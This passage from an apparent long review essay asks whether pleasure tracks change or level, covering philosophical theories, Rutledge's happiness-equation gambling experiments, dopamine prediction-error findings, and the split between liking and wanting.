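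Even if living people always want something, they can still enjoy what they already have. A person in a warm bath can want to stay in it, and that desire can go on being satisfied without the person moving on to another object. Hobbes is also describing happiness over a life rather than the pleasure of a moment. On his view, felicity requires movement, but pleasure could still be either a change or a state, because the pleasures a person moves between could each last for hours without changing.

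### Modern theories of pleasure

Many modern theories of pleasure, including phenomenal (or felt-quality) and attitudinal theories, don't mention change. *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure* (Broi, 2026) quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt's attitudinal theory, on which a pleasant experience makes the person want it to continue. Massin defines a pleasure as a mental episode that is good in itself for the person who has it. All of these theories are compatible with the change view, but none entails it. Perhaps experiences feel good, or people like them, only when they improve on something. That would be a discovery about what causes pleasure and wouldn't change the definitions.

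In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder defines pleasure in terms of change. He argues that to feel pleasure is to represent a net rise in the satisfaction of one's desires, relative to expectation. Suppose a football fan's desire for her team to win has a strength of 10, and she thinks they have an 80% chance. The expected satisfaction is 8, so a win is a rise of 2 and a loss is a fall of 8. The net change is the sum across all her desires. If she learns at the final whistle that a friend she was sure would visit isn't coming, and that desire has a strength of 5, the total is 2 − 5 = −3, so she feels bad even though her team won.

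This resembles the definition of happiness as prediction error, with desires in place of rewards. It implies a version of the change view in which change is measured against expectation. But for Schroeder pleasure is a representation, and representations can be wrong. A glider's variometer shows how fast the glider is climbing or sinking, and a faulty one can show a steady climb during level flight. Similarly, on Schroeder's theory, a drug might make someone feel lasting pleasure even though nothing in their life was getting better. When the representation is accurate, lasting pleasure requires things to keep turning out better than expected.

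The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that pleasure represents value. As Broi explains, on this theory a person who enjoys a dish represents it as good without needing a concept of goodness. Such a representation could work like the altimeter, showing how good the dish is, or like the variometer, showing how much better it is than whatever came before. The theory doesn't specify which, so it permits the change view. Broi objects to the theory on other grounds, arguing that people who take a painkiller for a headache want to get rid of the headache itself, not any bodily damage it might represent.

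Imperativists compare these experiences to commands. Colin Klein and Manolo Martínez developed the idea for pain. For Klein, pain in an ankle is a command to protect the ankle, and for Martínez, an unpleasant pain is a command to end the disturbance in the body. In *More of me! Less of me!* (2019), Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward argue that the command is about the experience itself, so a pleasant experience commands more of itself and an unpleasant one commands less. "More" implies a comparison between the future and the present, but not with any earlier or expected state, so imperativism also permits the change view without entailing it.

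### A bath, a headache and a quiet afternoon

Three cases distinguish these theories. In the first, someone has a long warm bath at the same time every evening, and a heater keeps the water at a constant temperature. In the second, someone's headache has just gone. In the third, someone is sitting in a garden feeling content, and nothing is happening.

| Theory | The change view | The bath, after ten minutes | Calm after the headache | Contentment |
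|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | Entails it for basic pleasures | Neutral once the body is warm | Neutral, but seems pleasant | Neutral |
| Aristotle | Denies it | Pleasant while the bather attends to it | Pleasant if some activity is going well | Pleasant if the mind is active |
| Epicurus | Denies it | Pleasant if nothing hurts or worries the bather | Pleasant | As pleasant as life gets |
| Schroeder | Entails it | Neutral once expectations have caught up | Pleasant if better than expected | Neutral |
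| Felt-quality, attitude, value and command theories | Permit it | Can be pleasant throughout | Can be pleasant | Can be pleasant |

The bath is a problem for Schroeder because the bather knows how warm the water will be. Schroeder can reply that the expectations that matter are gut-level ones, which may lag behind what a person knows. That is plausible for a first visit to a spa, but less so for a bath someone has taken every evening for ten years, unless gut-level expectations never adjust to experience. If they never adjusted, the pleasure wouldn't fade at all.

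Plato can more easily explain the first few minutes of a warm bath. The cold body is returning to its natural condition, which can be pleasant even if the bather fully expected it. He has more trouble explaining why the bath is still pleasant once the bather is warm. He can't say that the body is still recovering in tiny steps, because he holds that people don't feel small changes. He could say that the bather now enjoys the thought of having been cold, or that the pleasure has stopped and the bather is staying in out of laziness. Some baths do end that way, but it is hard to believe that all of them do.

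Relief is the best evidence for the change view. Having no headache usually feels like nothing much, but it feels wonderful just after a migraine. The level of pain is zero both times, so the difference must come from what went before. But this only shows that the earlier pain is a cause of the pleasure. The relieved person's present state may include loosening muscles, a clear memory of the migraine, and attention to spare. A felt-quality theorist can say that these make the calm feel good for as long as they last.

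Relief is awkward for theories on which pleasure commands its own continuation. If relief from a headache commands more relief, a person can keep obeying only by getting another headache, which nobody wants. Socrates laughed at people with a similar wish, who wanted to stay hungry for the sake of eating. Barlassina and Hayward, who defend a theory of this kind, could reply that other motives easily outweigh the command, or that the command is to prolong the good feeling and not the passage out of pain.

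Contentment raises difficulties for several theories that allow for it. Leonard Katz, in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, points out that a good mood may not be about anything. If so, it is unclear what a contented person represents as good. An attitude theorist can say that the person likes the experience of being content. Laura Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, objects that people absorbed in a painting or music don't seem to form a separate attitude of gladness, and that forming one might spoil their enjoyment. The same could be true of someone absorbed in a quiet afternoon. Sizer adds that attitude theories risk denying pleasure to animals such as mice, unless the attitude is so simple that we can hardly tell it apart from feeling good.

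Plato and Schroeder have to deny that steady contentment is a pleasure, unless they can find something in it that is changing. Plato could still value such a state. He thought a life of wisdom without pleasure or pain might be the most divine kind, since gods probably feel neither. A defender of the change view could add that contented people are mostly judging that their lives are going well, and that people can be satisfied with their lives while feeling little pleasure. But some contentment seems to be a feeling and not just a favourable opinion. The person in the garden can notice it in their chest and shoulders without thinking about their life.

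Sizer suggests that philosophers have used the word "pleasure" for two things, the excitement of pursuing something and the contentment of having it. She argues that different brain systems produce them. Aristotle says elsewhere in the *Ethics* that there is an activity of stillness, and that pleasure lies more in rest than in movement. If Sizer is right, Hobbes and Epicurus could each be right about one kind of pleasure, and the change view might hold for excitement but not for contentment.

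The dispute about the bath is harder to resolve by reflection alone. When a familiar pleasure persists, a defender of Schroeder's theory can suppose that some hidden expectation is still too low, just as Plato could suppose an unfelt lack. Testing the theory would require measuring what people expect separately from how they feel.

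## Do people's reports of happiness follow rewards or surprises?

To separate pleasure in an outcome from pleasure in a surprise, an experimenter has to know what people expected, but people are often unsure of that themselves. Gambles with known odds solve this problem. If a coin toss pays £2 or nothing, anyone who understands the odds expects £1 on average, so the experimenter can calculate the surprise before asking how the person feels.

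### A game of small bets

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while they made 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Some choices involved only gains, some involved only losses, and some were between nothing for certain and a gamble that could win or lose money. When people gambled, they waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three choices, they answered "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a cursor along a line.

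No prize was bigger than £3, but happiness typically differed by about 17 points out of 100 from one rating to the next. People became richer, finishing with £28.51 on average, but they did not become happier. Their average happiness was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be chance.

That result shows that happiness didn't follow the running total of people's winnings. Happiness could still be reward, because reward is what arrives at each step, and there is no sign that the typical payout grew during the game. Someone who enjoyed every pound equally, but for only a minute each, would also have ended the game no happier than they began.

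Rutledge and colleagues then fitted an equation to each person's ratings:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × certain rewards + w₂ × expected values + w₃ × prediction errors

The expected value is the average payout of a gamble the person chose, and the prediction error is the actual payout minus that average. A certain reward is a guaranteed sum the person took instead of gambling. Each of these three quantities is a running total in which an event's weight is multiplied by a forgetting factor with each later choice. The factor was 0.61 on average, so an event counts for 61% of its original weight after one choice, 37% after two and 8% after five. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline happiness.

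On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. That is a good fit, but the researchers had tuned its weights to those same ratings. When they used weights from the scanner group to predict ratings in their other experiments, the typical figure was lower, though still above 23%.

One of those experiments was a phone game with 18,420 unpaid players, who each made 30 choices and rated their happiness 12 times. The researchers split the players into 92 batches. All three weights were positive in every batch, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values in all but one batch. The pattern also held when the researchers used only each player's first rating after starting to choose, so it didn't depend on players having practice at rating their happiness.

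### How much of the expectation do people subtract?

According to Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness*, a short summary for the public, momentary happiness depends on "whether things are going better than expected" and not on how well they are going. The fitted weights support only part of this claim.

Daswani and Leike quote the scanner group's weights as 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. The ratings are rescaled so that 1 is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of a person's own answers. The original paper plots its weights in happiness points per pound, so 0.8 presumably means that getting £1 more than expected raises a person's rating by 0.8 standard deviations.

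For a gamble that has just ended, the equation gives:

change in happiness = 0.35 × expectation + 0.8 × (outcome − expectation)

= 0.8 × outcome − 0.45 × expectation

The number in front of the expectation would be zero if happiness followed only the reward, and −0.8 if it followed only the surprise. It is actually −0.45, so people subtracted about 56% of what they expected. The same result can be written as 0.35 × outcome + 0.45 × surprise, the same form as the mixed signal that Dubey and colleagues gave their simulated agents.

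Surprise does affect reported happiness, as the gambling experiments by Mellers and colleagues also suggested. When a person gets nothing from a gamble, their happiness falls by 0.45 if they could have won £2 and rises by 0.45 if they could have lost £2. The reward is zero both times, so reward alone can't explain the difference.

Rutledge and colleagues apply this to a delayed flight. Suppose an airline tells passengers that there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, and then that the delay will be one hour. If an hour's delay is as bad as losing £1, the expected outcome was −3 and the actual outcome is −1. The total is 0.8 × (−1) − 0.45 × (−3), or 0.55, so the passengers end up happier than if nobody had mentioned a delay. They add that frightening passengers this way might have other downsides for the airline.

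High expectations can also make people happier before they learn the result. In a version of the game with 21 people, players weren't told the outcome of half the gambles, only that it had been added to their total. They were still happier after choosing gambles with a higher average payout. Lowering one's expectations therefore makes the wait for a result less pleasant.

Taken literally, the equation implies that people never get used to a steady reward. If someone received a guaranteed £1 at every choice, the latest pound would raise their happiness by 0.52 standard deviations, the one before it by 0.52 × 0.61, and so on. Their happiness would level off at about 1.3 standard deviations above baseline and stay there for as long as the payments continued. Rutledge and colleagues expect that people would adapt to a lasting change in rewards as their estimates caught up, but their equation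 has no term for this and their game didn't test it.

Someone who thinks happiness is pure prediction error could reasonably reply that people get news twice in each gamble, once when they see the options and again when they see the result. Suppose they have learned that the average choice is worth about nothing, and then a gamble worth £1 on average appears. That is a pleasant surprise of £1. If the gamble pays £2, that is a second surprise of £1. The surprises add up to £2, the whole reward. If both affected happiness equally when people rated it, the gamble's expected value would cancel out and happiness would seem to follow the reward.

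On this interpretation, the weight of 0.35 means that some of the pleasure from the earlier surprise has faded by the time people answer, and doesn't show that they enjoy expected rewards as such. The game can't separate the two explanations because its choices were worth so little on average. Researchers could separate them by raising the average payout and keeping it high until everyone expected it. Happiness should then return to baseline if it depends only on prediction error, but stay higher if it partly depends on reward.

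### Recent rewards predict happiness almost as well

The basic result has held up in another laboratory. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) published their main plan, then repeated the game with 50 people in Belgium, using euros and half the original stakes. On a happiness scale from 0 to 1, the average weights were 0.14 for certain rewards, 0.06 for expected values and 0.15 for prediction errors. So people subtracted 60% of their expectations from the reward, close to the original result.

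But when the researchers compared nine equations, the original was the best for only 26% of people. A simpler equation, which used the outcomes and ignored expectations, was the best for another 20%. On average, the original accounted for 50% of the variation in ratings and the simpler one for 43%. People also remembered more of the game than in the original experiment. Their average forgetting factor was 0.81, which means an event still has 35% of its weight after five choices. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues suggest that people remembered more because they were shown their running total between ratings.

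Daswani and Leike tested their own definition of happiness on the phone data. They removed the 762 players whose ratings never changed, which left 17,658. Their model assumed that players expected the better of the two options in front of them and expected later choices to yield the average of what they had received so far. For each player, Daswani and Leike adjusted only the rate at which past happiness faded.

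The average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56 for Daswani and Leike's model, 0.60 for the equation from Rutledge and colleagues, and 0.59 for a model that simply added up the rewards, usually giving recent ones more weight. Daswani and Leike's model also reached 0.60 when they made losses count for more than gains. These averages are very close, considering how much the fit varied from player to player.

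Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so subtracting it changed little. A choice was worth 5.5 points on average, but a single choice could gain or lose as many as 220. Their model was also at a disadvantage because they derived it from theory, whereas Rutledge and colleagues had fitted three weights to people's ratings in a similar game. Still, Daswani and Leike cite the original experiment elsewhere in their paper as showing that happiness and reward cannot be equated, and their reanalysis doesn't support that.

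They also found that, for most players, the best forgetting factor was either close to 0, so that only the latest event counted, or close to 1, so that the first choices in the game counted almost as much as the last. Daswani and Leike suggest that players may not have known whether to report how they felt at that instant or about the whole game. If so, an average forgetting factor such as 0.61 may describe few people.

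### Winning a race

A different kind of game makes it easier to separate surprise from reward. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) asked 75 people to bet on races between two cars. Before each race, the players saw how many points each car would earn them if it won. These prizes were random, so players couldn't learn to predict them. The players weren't told each car's chance of winning and had to work it out from the results. In one version, the same car won 80% of the races. In the other, the cars swapped win rates every 20 races.

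This allowed Blain and Rutledge to distinguish errors about reward from errors about probability. Suppose a player thinks one car has an 80% chance of winning a prize of 40 points. They expect 32 points on average, so a win gives them 8 more than they expected. If they think another car has a 20% chance of winning 10 points, they expect 2, so a win again gives them 8 more than they expected. But if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the first win exceeds the player's estimate of the probability by 0.2 and the second by 0.8. Only the error about probability helps the player learn which car is better.

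Happiness followed the errors about probability more closely than the errors about points. In the version with steady odds, errors about probability accounted for 50% of the variation in ratings, and errors about points accounted for 38%. With changing odds, the figures were 44% and 39%. The size of the prize had little effect on how happy players felt afterwards, but it did influence which car they bet on. If the less likely winner offered a better average payout, they bet on it in 61% of cases with steady odds and 76% with changing odds.

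As in the gambling game, the best version of the equation also had a term for what people expected, here their estimated chance of winning. With steady odds, this term had a weight of 0.74, and the error (the result minus the estimated chance) had a weight of 1.32. Together, these terms equal 1.32 × result − 0.58 × estimated chance, so reported happiness followed the result minus 44% of the estimated chance. With changing odds, only 18% was subtracted.

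| Experiment | Weight on expectation | Weight on surprise | Share of expectation subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutledge and colleagues, scanner group | 0.35 | 0.80 | 56% |
| Vanhasbroeck and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Blain and Rutledge, steady odds | 0.74 | 1.32 | 44% |
| Blain and Rutledge, changing odds | 0.94 | 1.14 | 18% |

The weights use different units, so only the last column is comparable across experiments. People subtracted less than their full expectation in every experiment. They subtracted very little when the odds kept changing, which Blain and Rutledge suggest may be because people had no firm expectation just after the cars had swapped places.

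If people subtract so little, a model without expectations should do nearly as well, and it did. Blain and Rutledge tried a model that counted recent wins and losses, weighted separately. It accounted for 57% of the variation in reported happiness when the odds were steady and 63% when they changed, compared with 58% and 62% for the best model with expectations. After allowing for wins and losses, they found a faint sign that higher expectations made people less happy when the odds were steady, but no clear sign of this when the odds changed.

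The count can still partly reflect expectations. A player who always expects an 80% chance of winning gets an error of 0.2 from a win and −0.8 from a loss, so if happiness follows surprises, a loss should lower it four times as much as a win raises it. A model with separate weights for wins and losses can reproduce this difference without including expectations. Losses did matter more than wins, and the gap was bigger with steady odds, where players won 81% of their bets, than with changing odds, where they won 63%, which fits an effect of surprise. However, if each player was comparing results with their own record, the players who won most often should have had the biggest gap, and they did not.

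The paper's title contrasts learning with reward, and that contrast may therefore be too strong. Winning a race can be a reward in itself, whatever it pays. The screen framed the chosen car in green when it won, and in red with a cross through it when it lost. If people simply liked winning, their reports of happiness would show much of the same pattern.

Other results from the same experiment also make it harder to see happiness as a direct measure of what the brain learns from. Players corrected their estimates about three times as fast when the odds kept changing, which makes sense because old results soon became useless. But their happiness depended on about six or seven past races whether or not the odds kept changing, and the players who learned fastest weren't the ones whose happiness reacted most to errors.

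*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that people tend to feel better in perception experiments when they predict correctly, even with nothing to win or lose. In gambling games, they feel better when they get more than they predicted. The paper's explanation is that an error about reward is good or bad news depending on its direction, while an unexpected picture or sound need not be either.

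### Happiness about things other than money

All these comparisons depend on knowing what counts as a reward for the person. Experimenters use money or points because they can measure them, but players may care about other things.

In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* (Chew, Blain and colleagues, 2021), 33 people played a game in which they chose a box containing points, then steered a cursor past four barriers to reach it. Only the points affected their pay, and all of them said afterwards that they had understood this. They were still happier when they avoided every barrier, with an average rating of 63.5, compared with 60.0 when they hit at least one. Their average rating was 63.8 when the box had more points and 59.5 when it had fewer, a difference of about the same size. Points alone accounted for 19% of the variation in happiness, and points and steering together accounted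 for 26%.

Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that people's happiness during a game also depended partly on what a partner received. Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, looked at whether it matters who made the choice. They compare the situation to one where you pick an untried restaurant for dinner with a friend, and your meal is fine but your friend's is bad.

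In two experiments, with 40 and 44 people, participants played in pairs. A risky choice started a separate lottery for each partner, so one could win while the other lost. Participants became less happy when their partner did badly, and the drop was larger when they had made the choice themselves. An equation with only the participant's own rewards and surprises accounted for 33% of the variation in happiness in one experiment and 37% in the other. Adding the partner's surprises that resulted from the participant's choices raised this to 36% and 42%.

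Someone who equates happiness with prediction error can say that a friend's good meal and a clean run past the barriers are both part of the reward. That seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers can count anything that turns out to affect happiness as a reward, they can make almost any theory of how happiness relates to reward fit the data. To test the theory, they would need some other evidence of what a person finds rewarding, such as what the person will give up to get it.

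### Surprises outside the laboratory

The effect also appears outside the games. Villano and colleagues found that prediction errors about exam performance affected students' emotions in daily life, as Blain and Rutledge report. As in the games, students usually have an expectation beforehand and receive the result as a number or letter, but a grade matters more to them than the small sums at stake in the games.

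Exam results are a poor test of whether happiness follows the surprise or the reward, because a grade that beats expectations also tends to be a good grade. To separate the two, researchers have to compare students who got the same grade but expected different ones. Even then, a surprising grade changes students' expectations about the future, such as getting a place on a course, so their pleasure may come from better prospects.

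Villano and colleagues also found that students were more likely to revise their expected grades after an unexpectedly high grade than after an unexpectedly low one, according to Vandendriessche and Palminteri (2023) in *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life*. If this went on, students' expectations would become too high, and they would be disappointed more often than pleased. The study measured beliefs, not moods, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

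Eldar and colleagues mention studies of larger populations that link wellbeing to things like sports results and sunshine, but warn that this research is correlational. Sunshine might please people because it is rewarding in itself, through its warmth, or because it is a surprise, as on a sunny day in a rainy month. Comparing forecast sunny days with unforecast ones would help to separate these effects, since only the surprise would differ.

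### What a few minutes of play can show

*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study using the gambling game. Four of its five experiments used the game, and those four had 1,142 participants, including 116 patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. In every group, surprises had a larger weight than expectations, as in the earlier studies.

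Wang and colleagues also had to account for mood drifting during the game, so they included a term for each person that moves happiness steadily up or down over time, regardless of outcomes. Neither reward nor prediction error predicts such a drift when the payouts stay much the same and people know the odds. Boredom or thoughts of other things the player could be doing might explain a downward drift. An experimenter who ignored the drift could mistake it for a slow reaction to rewards.

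People may also adjust the happiness scale to suit the game. A prize of £3 or less seems unlikely to make a person's life feel 17 points better out of 100, even for a minute. A player might instead use the top of the scale to mean "as happy as this game is likely to make me". Their answers would then show which outcomes pleased them more, but wouldn't reliably show how good they felt compared with times outside the game.

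Players might also report how well they are doing rather than how they feel. Rutledge and colleagues tested this with 22 people by keeping the current winnings on the screen, even during the ratings. Compared with the scanner experiment, players whose winnings grew more did show a somewhat better change in happiness from start to finish, but the last ten choices were enough to account for it. So players were probably not just reporting their total winnings, though they could still have been judging how the last few gambles had gone.

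The most important limit is that the equation describes how a person's happiness moves around their baseline, but doesn't explain the baseline, w₀, which researchers simply estimate for each person. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, which uses the same equation, treats w₀ as the person's set point, the level to which their happiness tends to return. Researchers also often rescale ratings by each person's own average and spread, which removes differences in baseline between people before the comparison begins.

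Those differences matter for hedonic wellbeing, or how good a person's experience feels. Suppose one player's baseline is 70 and another's is 40, and both react to every gamble the same way. The equation fits the second player just as well as the first, though the first is far happier. If the baseline depends on how good someone's life is, the level view could explain most of their happiness, while the change view explains how it rises and falls during the game. The baseline might also depend on temperament, or on how the person uses the scale.

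Wang and colleagues found that the baseline and the reactions vary separately. People with more of the distress common to depression and anxiety had a lower baseline. People with more symptoms specific to depression reacted less to surprises, and this was also true of the patients. Those with more symptoms specific to anxiety reacted slightly more, but only when the researchers combined the three non-patient groups. The patients showed no such pattern.

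If a person's expectations are accurate, their surprises average out to zero. Reacting strongly to surprises then makes their highs and lows bigger but doesn't change how happy they are overall. Their average happiness depends on their baseline and on how much pleasure they take in rewards they expected. Rutledge and colleagues mention the possibility that life satisfaction reflects momentary happiness added up over a longer period. If so, surprises would contribute almost nothing to it, despite their prominence in a twenty-minute game, and most of the difference between a satisfied person and a dissatisfied one would come from the part of the equation that the game leaves unexplained.

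## Is pleasure the brain's teaching signal?

People's reports of happiness follow a mixture of reward and surprise. Some brain cells follow surprise much more closely. These cells release dopamine, a chemical involved in movement, motivation and learning. Most of the evidence suggests that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure, although it is popularly known as the brain's pleasure chemical. If it did, these cells would be strong evidence that pleasure is a prediction error.

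### A monkey and a drop of juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) uses reinforcement learning to explain recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

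The prediction error behaves in the same way. If the juice is a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the error when an untrained monkey gets the juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, because the monkey expects nothing. A trained monkey still can't predict when the light will come on, so the light raises its estimated return from 0 to 1, and the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice follows, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If no juice comes, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

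The match wasn't perfect, because between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded this way, and many also fired the first few times the monkey met something new. But they responded similarly to juice and a piece of apple, as we'd expect if the signal puts different rewards on one scale.

There is also evidence that dopamine causes learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food is no surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues substituted for the missing surprise by artificially activating rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats then learned about the added cue.

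If these bursts were pleasure, a trained monkey would enjoy the light but not the juice. That is hard to believe, but the recordings alone can't rule it out because they don't show what the monkey enjoyed.

### Is dopamine really a prediction error?

Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they expect researchers to revise the theory heavily or abandon it. Some of the exceptions look compatible with a modified theory. For example, dopamine climbs steadily as animals approach a reward they fully expect, which a simple prediction error should not do, but the climb can be explained by assuming that the estimated return rises more and more steeply near the goal. Other exceptions are harder to explain. Dopamine neurons can react when one reward replaces another of similar size, and dopamine contributes to learning even when there is no reward.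 It may therefore signal errors in many kinds of predictions, or that an event is important.

The main rival theory is called "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR. A prediction-error learner estimates what will follow a cue, while an ANCCR learner works backwards from a reward to the cues that usually come before it. One recent set of experiments on mice supports prediction error, and another supports ANCCR.

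In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time. They then gave the mice extra water on trials that had previously been blank, without warning for one group and after a different odour for another. Both groups got the same amount of extra water, but only the mice that got it without warning licked less in anticipation after the original odour. Their dopamine response to that odour also shrank more than the other group's.

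A prediction error can explain this because it subtracts what the animal expected just before the odour. With invented numbers, if the odour raises the estimated return from 0.05 to 0.75, the error is 0.7. If water might arrive at any moment, the estimate before the odour could already be 0.3, and the error is only 0.45. When a second odour comes before the extra water, the estimate before the first odour stays low, so the error stays large. ANCCR predicted similar responses in both groups, and Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings without finding one that fitted the results.

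But ANCCR does better at explaining how fast mice learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played mice a tone and then gave them sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 pairings on average to learn the connection. With ten minutes between trials, they needed 8.8, so both groups took about an hour and a half to learn. Their dopamine responses to the tone showed the same tenfold difference, developing after 36 pairings with the shorter interval and 3.6 with the longer one.

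Mice given only six pairings a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly, so thirst and the number of nights' sleep didn't explain the difference. The rule held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes but not for gaps of an hour, when mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3. ANCCR produces this pattern, but standard prediction-error models don't, because the amount they learn from each pairing doesn't depend on how rare the reward is. Burke and colleagues also tried a prediction-error model whose learning rate grew with the gap between rewards. It came closer but still needed too much training when rewards were far apart.

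Neither theory explains everything, but dopamine does seem to follow changes in estimated return. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes an experiment in which its author's group suddenly moved mice towards or away from a reward in virtual reality. Dopamine briefly rose after a jump forward and fell after a jump back. The essay argues that ANCCR can't reproduce this.

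Anyone who equates pleasure with prediction error has to show that prediction errors feel good, even if dopamine signals them. If dopamine turns out not to, they will also have to find that signal somewhere else in the brain.

### Liking without wanting, and wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "liking" a reward, the brain process behind pleasure, from "wanting" it, the process that pulls us towards it. They often put the words in quotation marks because both processes may occur without any conscious feeling.

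Rats can't tell us how much they like a food, but their facial expressions give some evidence. They lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them, but when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever.

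Opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and the brain's own endorphins, have a different effect. Rats lick their lips more for the same sugar after a tiny injection of an opioid drug into any of a few small brain sites that Berridge calls hedonic hotspots. One of these sites is in the nucleus accumbens, a region that also receives a lot of dopamine. Injections elsewhere in that region can make rats eat more without showing more signs of liking the food.

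Lip-licking varies with hunger and with what the animal has learned about a food, so it is more than a fixed reflex to sugar. This shows that the rat's brain evaluates the taste, but not that the rat feels anything.

Addiction seems to separate craving from enjoyment in people as well, and people can describe their feelings. In Berridge and Robinson's theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to the drug and to reminders of it, so craving grows even if enjoyment stays the same or shrinks. Relief from withdrawal could explain some of this, since a person might take a drug they no longer enjoy to stop feeling ill. That explanation is weaker when someone relapses months after withdrawal has ended.

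Berridge's review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, doesn't raise ordinary volunteers' ratings of pleasure. It also reports that the size of the dopamine surge after L-DOPA or amphetamine is a poor predictor of how much people like the drug, but a better predictor of how much more of it they want.

Wanting may also explain why a monkey reaches for the lever as soon as the light comes on. In the preprint *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026), Hennig, Burrell and colleagues argue that dopamine bursts directly drive learned responses like this one, as well as helping the animal learn them. If so, the same burst could change both what the animal does now and what it does next time, without being pleasant.

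### Pleasure as an input

If pleasure isn't the dopamine signal, it could be one of its inputs. In the model that Schultz and colleagues used, dopamine neurons receive information about the reward from elsewhere in the brain and add it to the change in estimated return to get the prediction error. When a trained monkey gets its juice, this error is zero, but the reward is still 1.

If liking supplies that reward, the monkey can enjoy the juice every time without learning anything new from it. A person can likewise enjoy a warm bath every night, even with nothing left to learn from it.

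On this account, pleasure trains an animal through the prediction error but is not itself the error. The first step of the argument about human values, that pleasure works as a training signal, could then be true. But the disappearance of the dopamine burst would not be evidence for the second step, that the signal tracks change rather than level.

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. The brain might instead use an unfelt signal as its reward, such as the gut's detection of sugar, while pleasure is a separate effect of eating. One test would be to inject an opioid into a hotspot and record the dopamine neurons when the rat gets some unexpected sugar. If liking is the input, the same sugar should produce a bigger burst than it does without the opioid.

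### A drug that made small wins more pleasant

The evidence from people does not fit neatly into a division between dopamine for wanting and opioids for liking. *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* found that the drug did not improve mood in healthy volunteers. Most earlier trials of drugs that act mainly on dopamine had similar results, but they were small, typically with 10 to 40 people. Amphetamine reliably improves mood, but it also acts on chemicals other than dopamine.

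However, L-DOPA can affect how much pleasure people expect. *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* found that people gave higher estimates of how much they would enjoy various future events after imagining those events under the drug. Someone could therefore look forward to a holiday more without feeling any better today.

In 2015, Rutledge and colleagues gave people L-DOPA or a placebo while they played the gambling game and rated their happiness. The drug made people happier after small rewards. If dopamine were involved only in learning and wanting, the drug should not have changed how people felt about money they had already won.

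One explanation is that happiness ratings in the game depend partly on surprise as well as liking, and extra dopamine might strengthen the surprise. But then the drug should also have made large rewards more pleasant, unless people were already about as pleased with those as the game could make them. Another possibility is that the drug made people keener to keep playing, and they reported this as happiness. Or dopamine may contribute to the pleasure of winning money, though not to the pleasure of tasting sugar.

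The result doesn't contradict the mood studies, because a drug that changes reactions to good events might make no difference until one happens, and people filling in a mood questionnaire aren't winning anything. But the result means that the rats' lip-licking can't answer the question for every kind of pleasure.

### Food when hungry and food when full

An input to the teaching signal could itself be relative to the state of the body. The physiologist Michel Cabanac found that the same stimulus can feel pleasant or unpleasant depending on that state. People enjoyed a sweet drink on an empty stomach but found it unpleasant after drinking a lot of sugar solution. Cool water on the hand felt good to people who were too hot and bad to people who were too cold.

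Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this kind of dependence into reinforcement learning. In their model, the body has targets for quantities such as energy and temperature, and reward is the fall in its distance from them:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose the body's energy target is 10 and distance from it is measured as the square of the gap, which makes large shortages count disproportionately. A hungry person with an energy level of 4 has a distance of 6², or 36. If each bite of food provides 1 unit of energy, the first bite reduces the distance to 25, a reward of 11. The next five bites give rewards of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The person is now full, and another bite would give a reward of −1. The six-bite meal has a total reward of 36 for someone who starts at 4 and −36 for someone who starts at 10.

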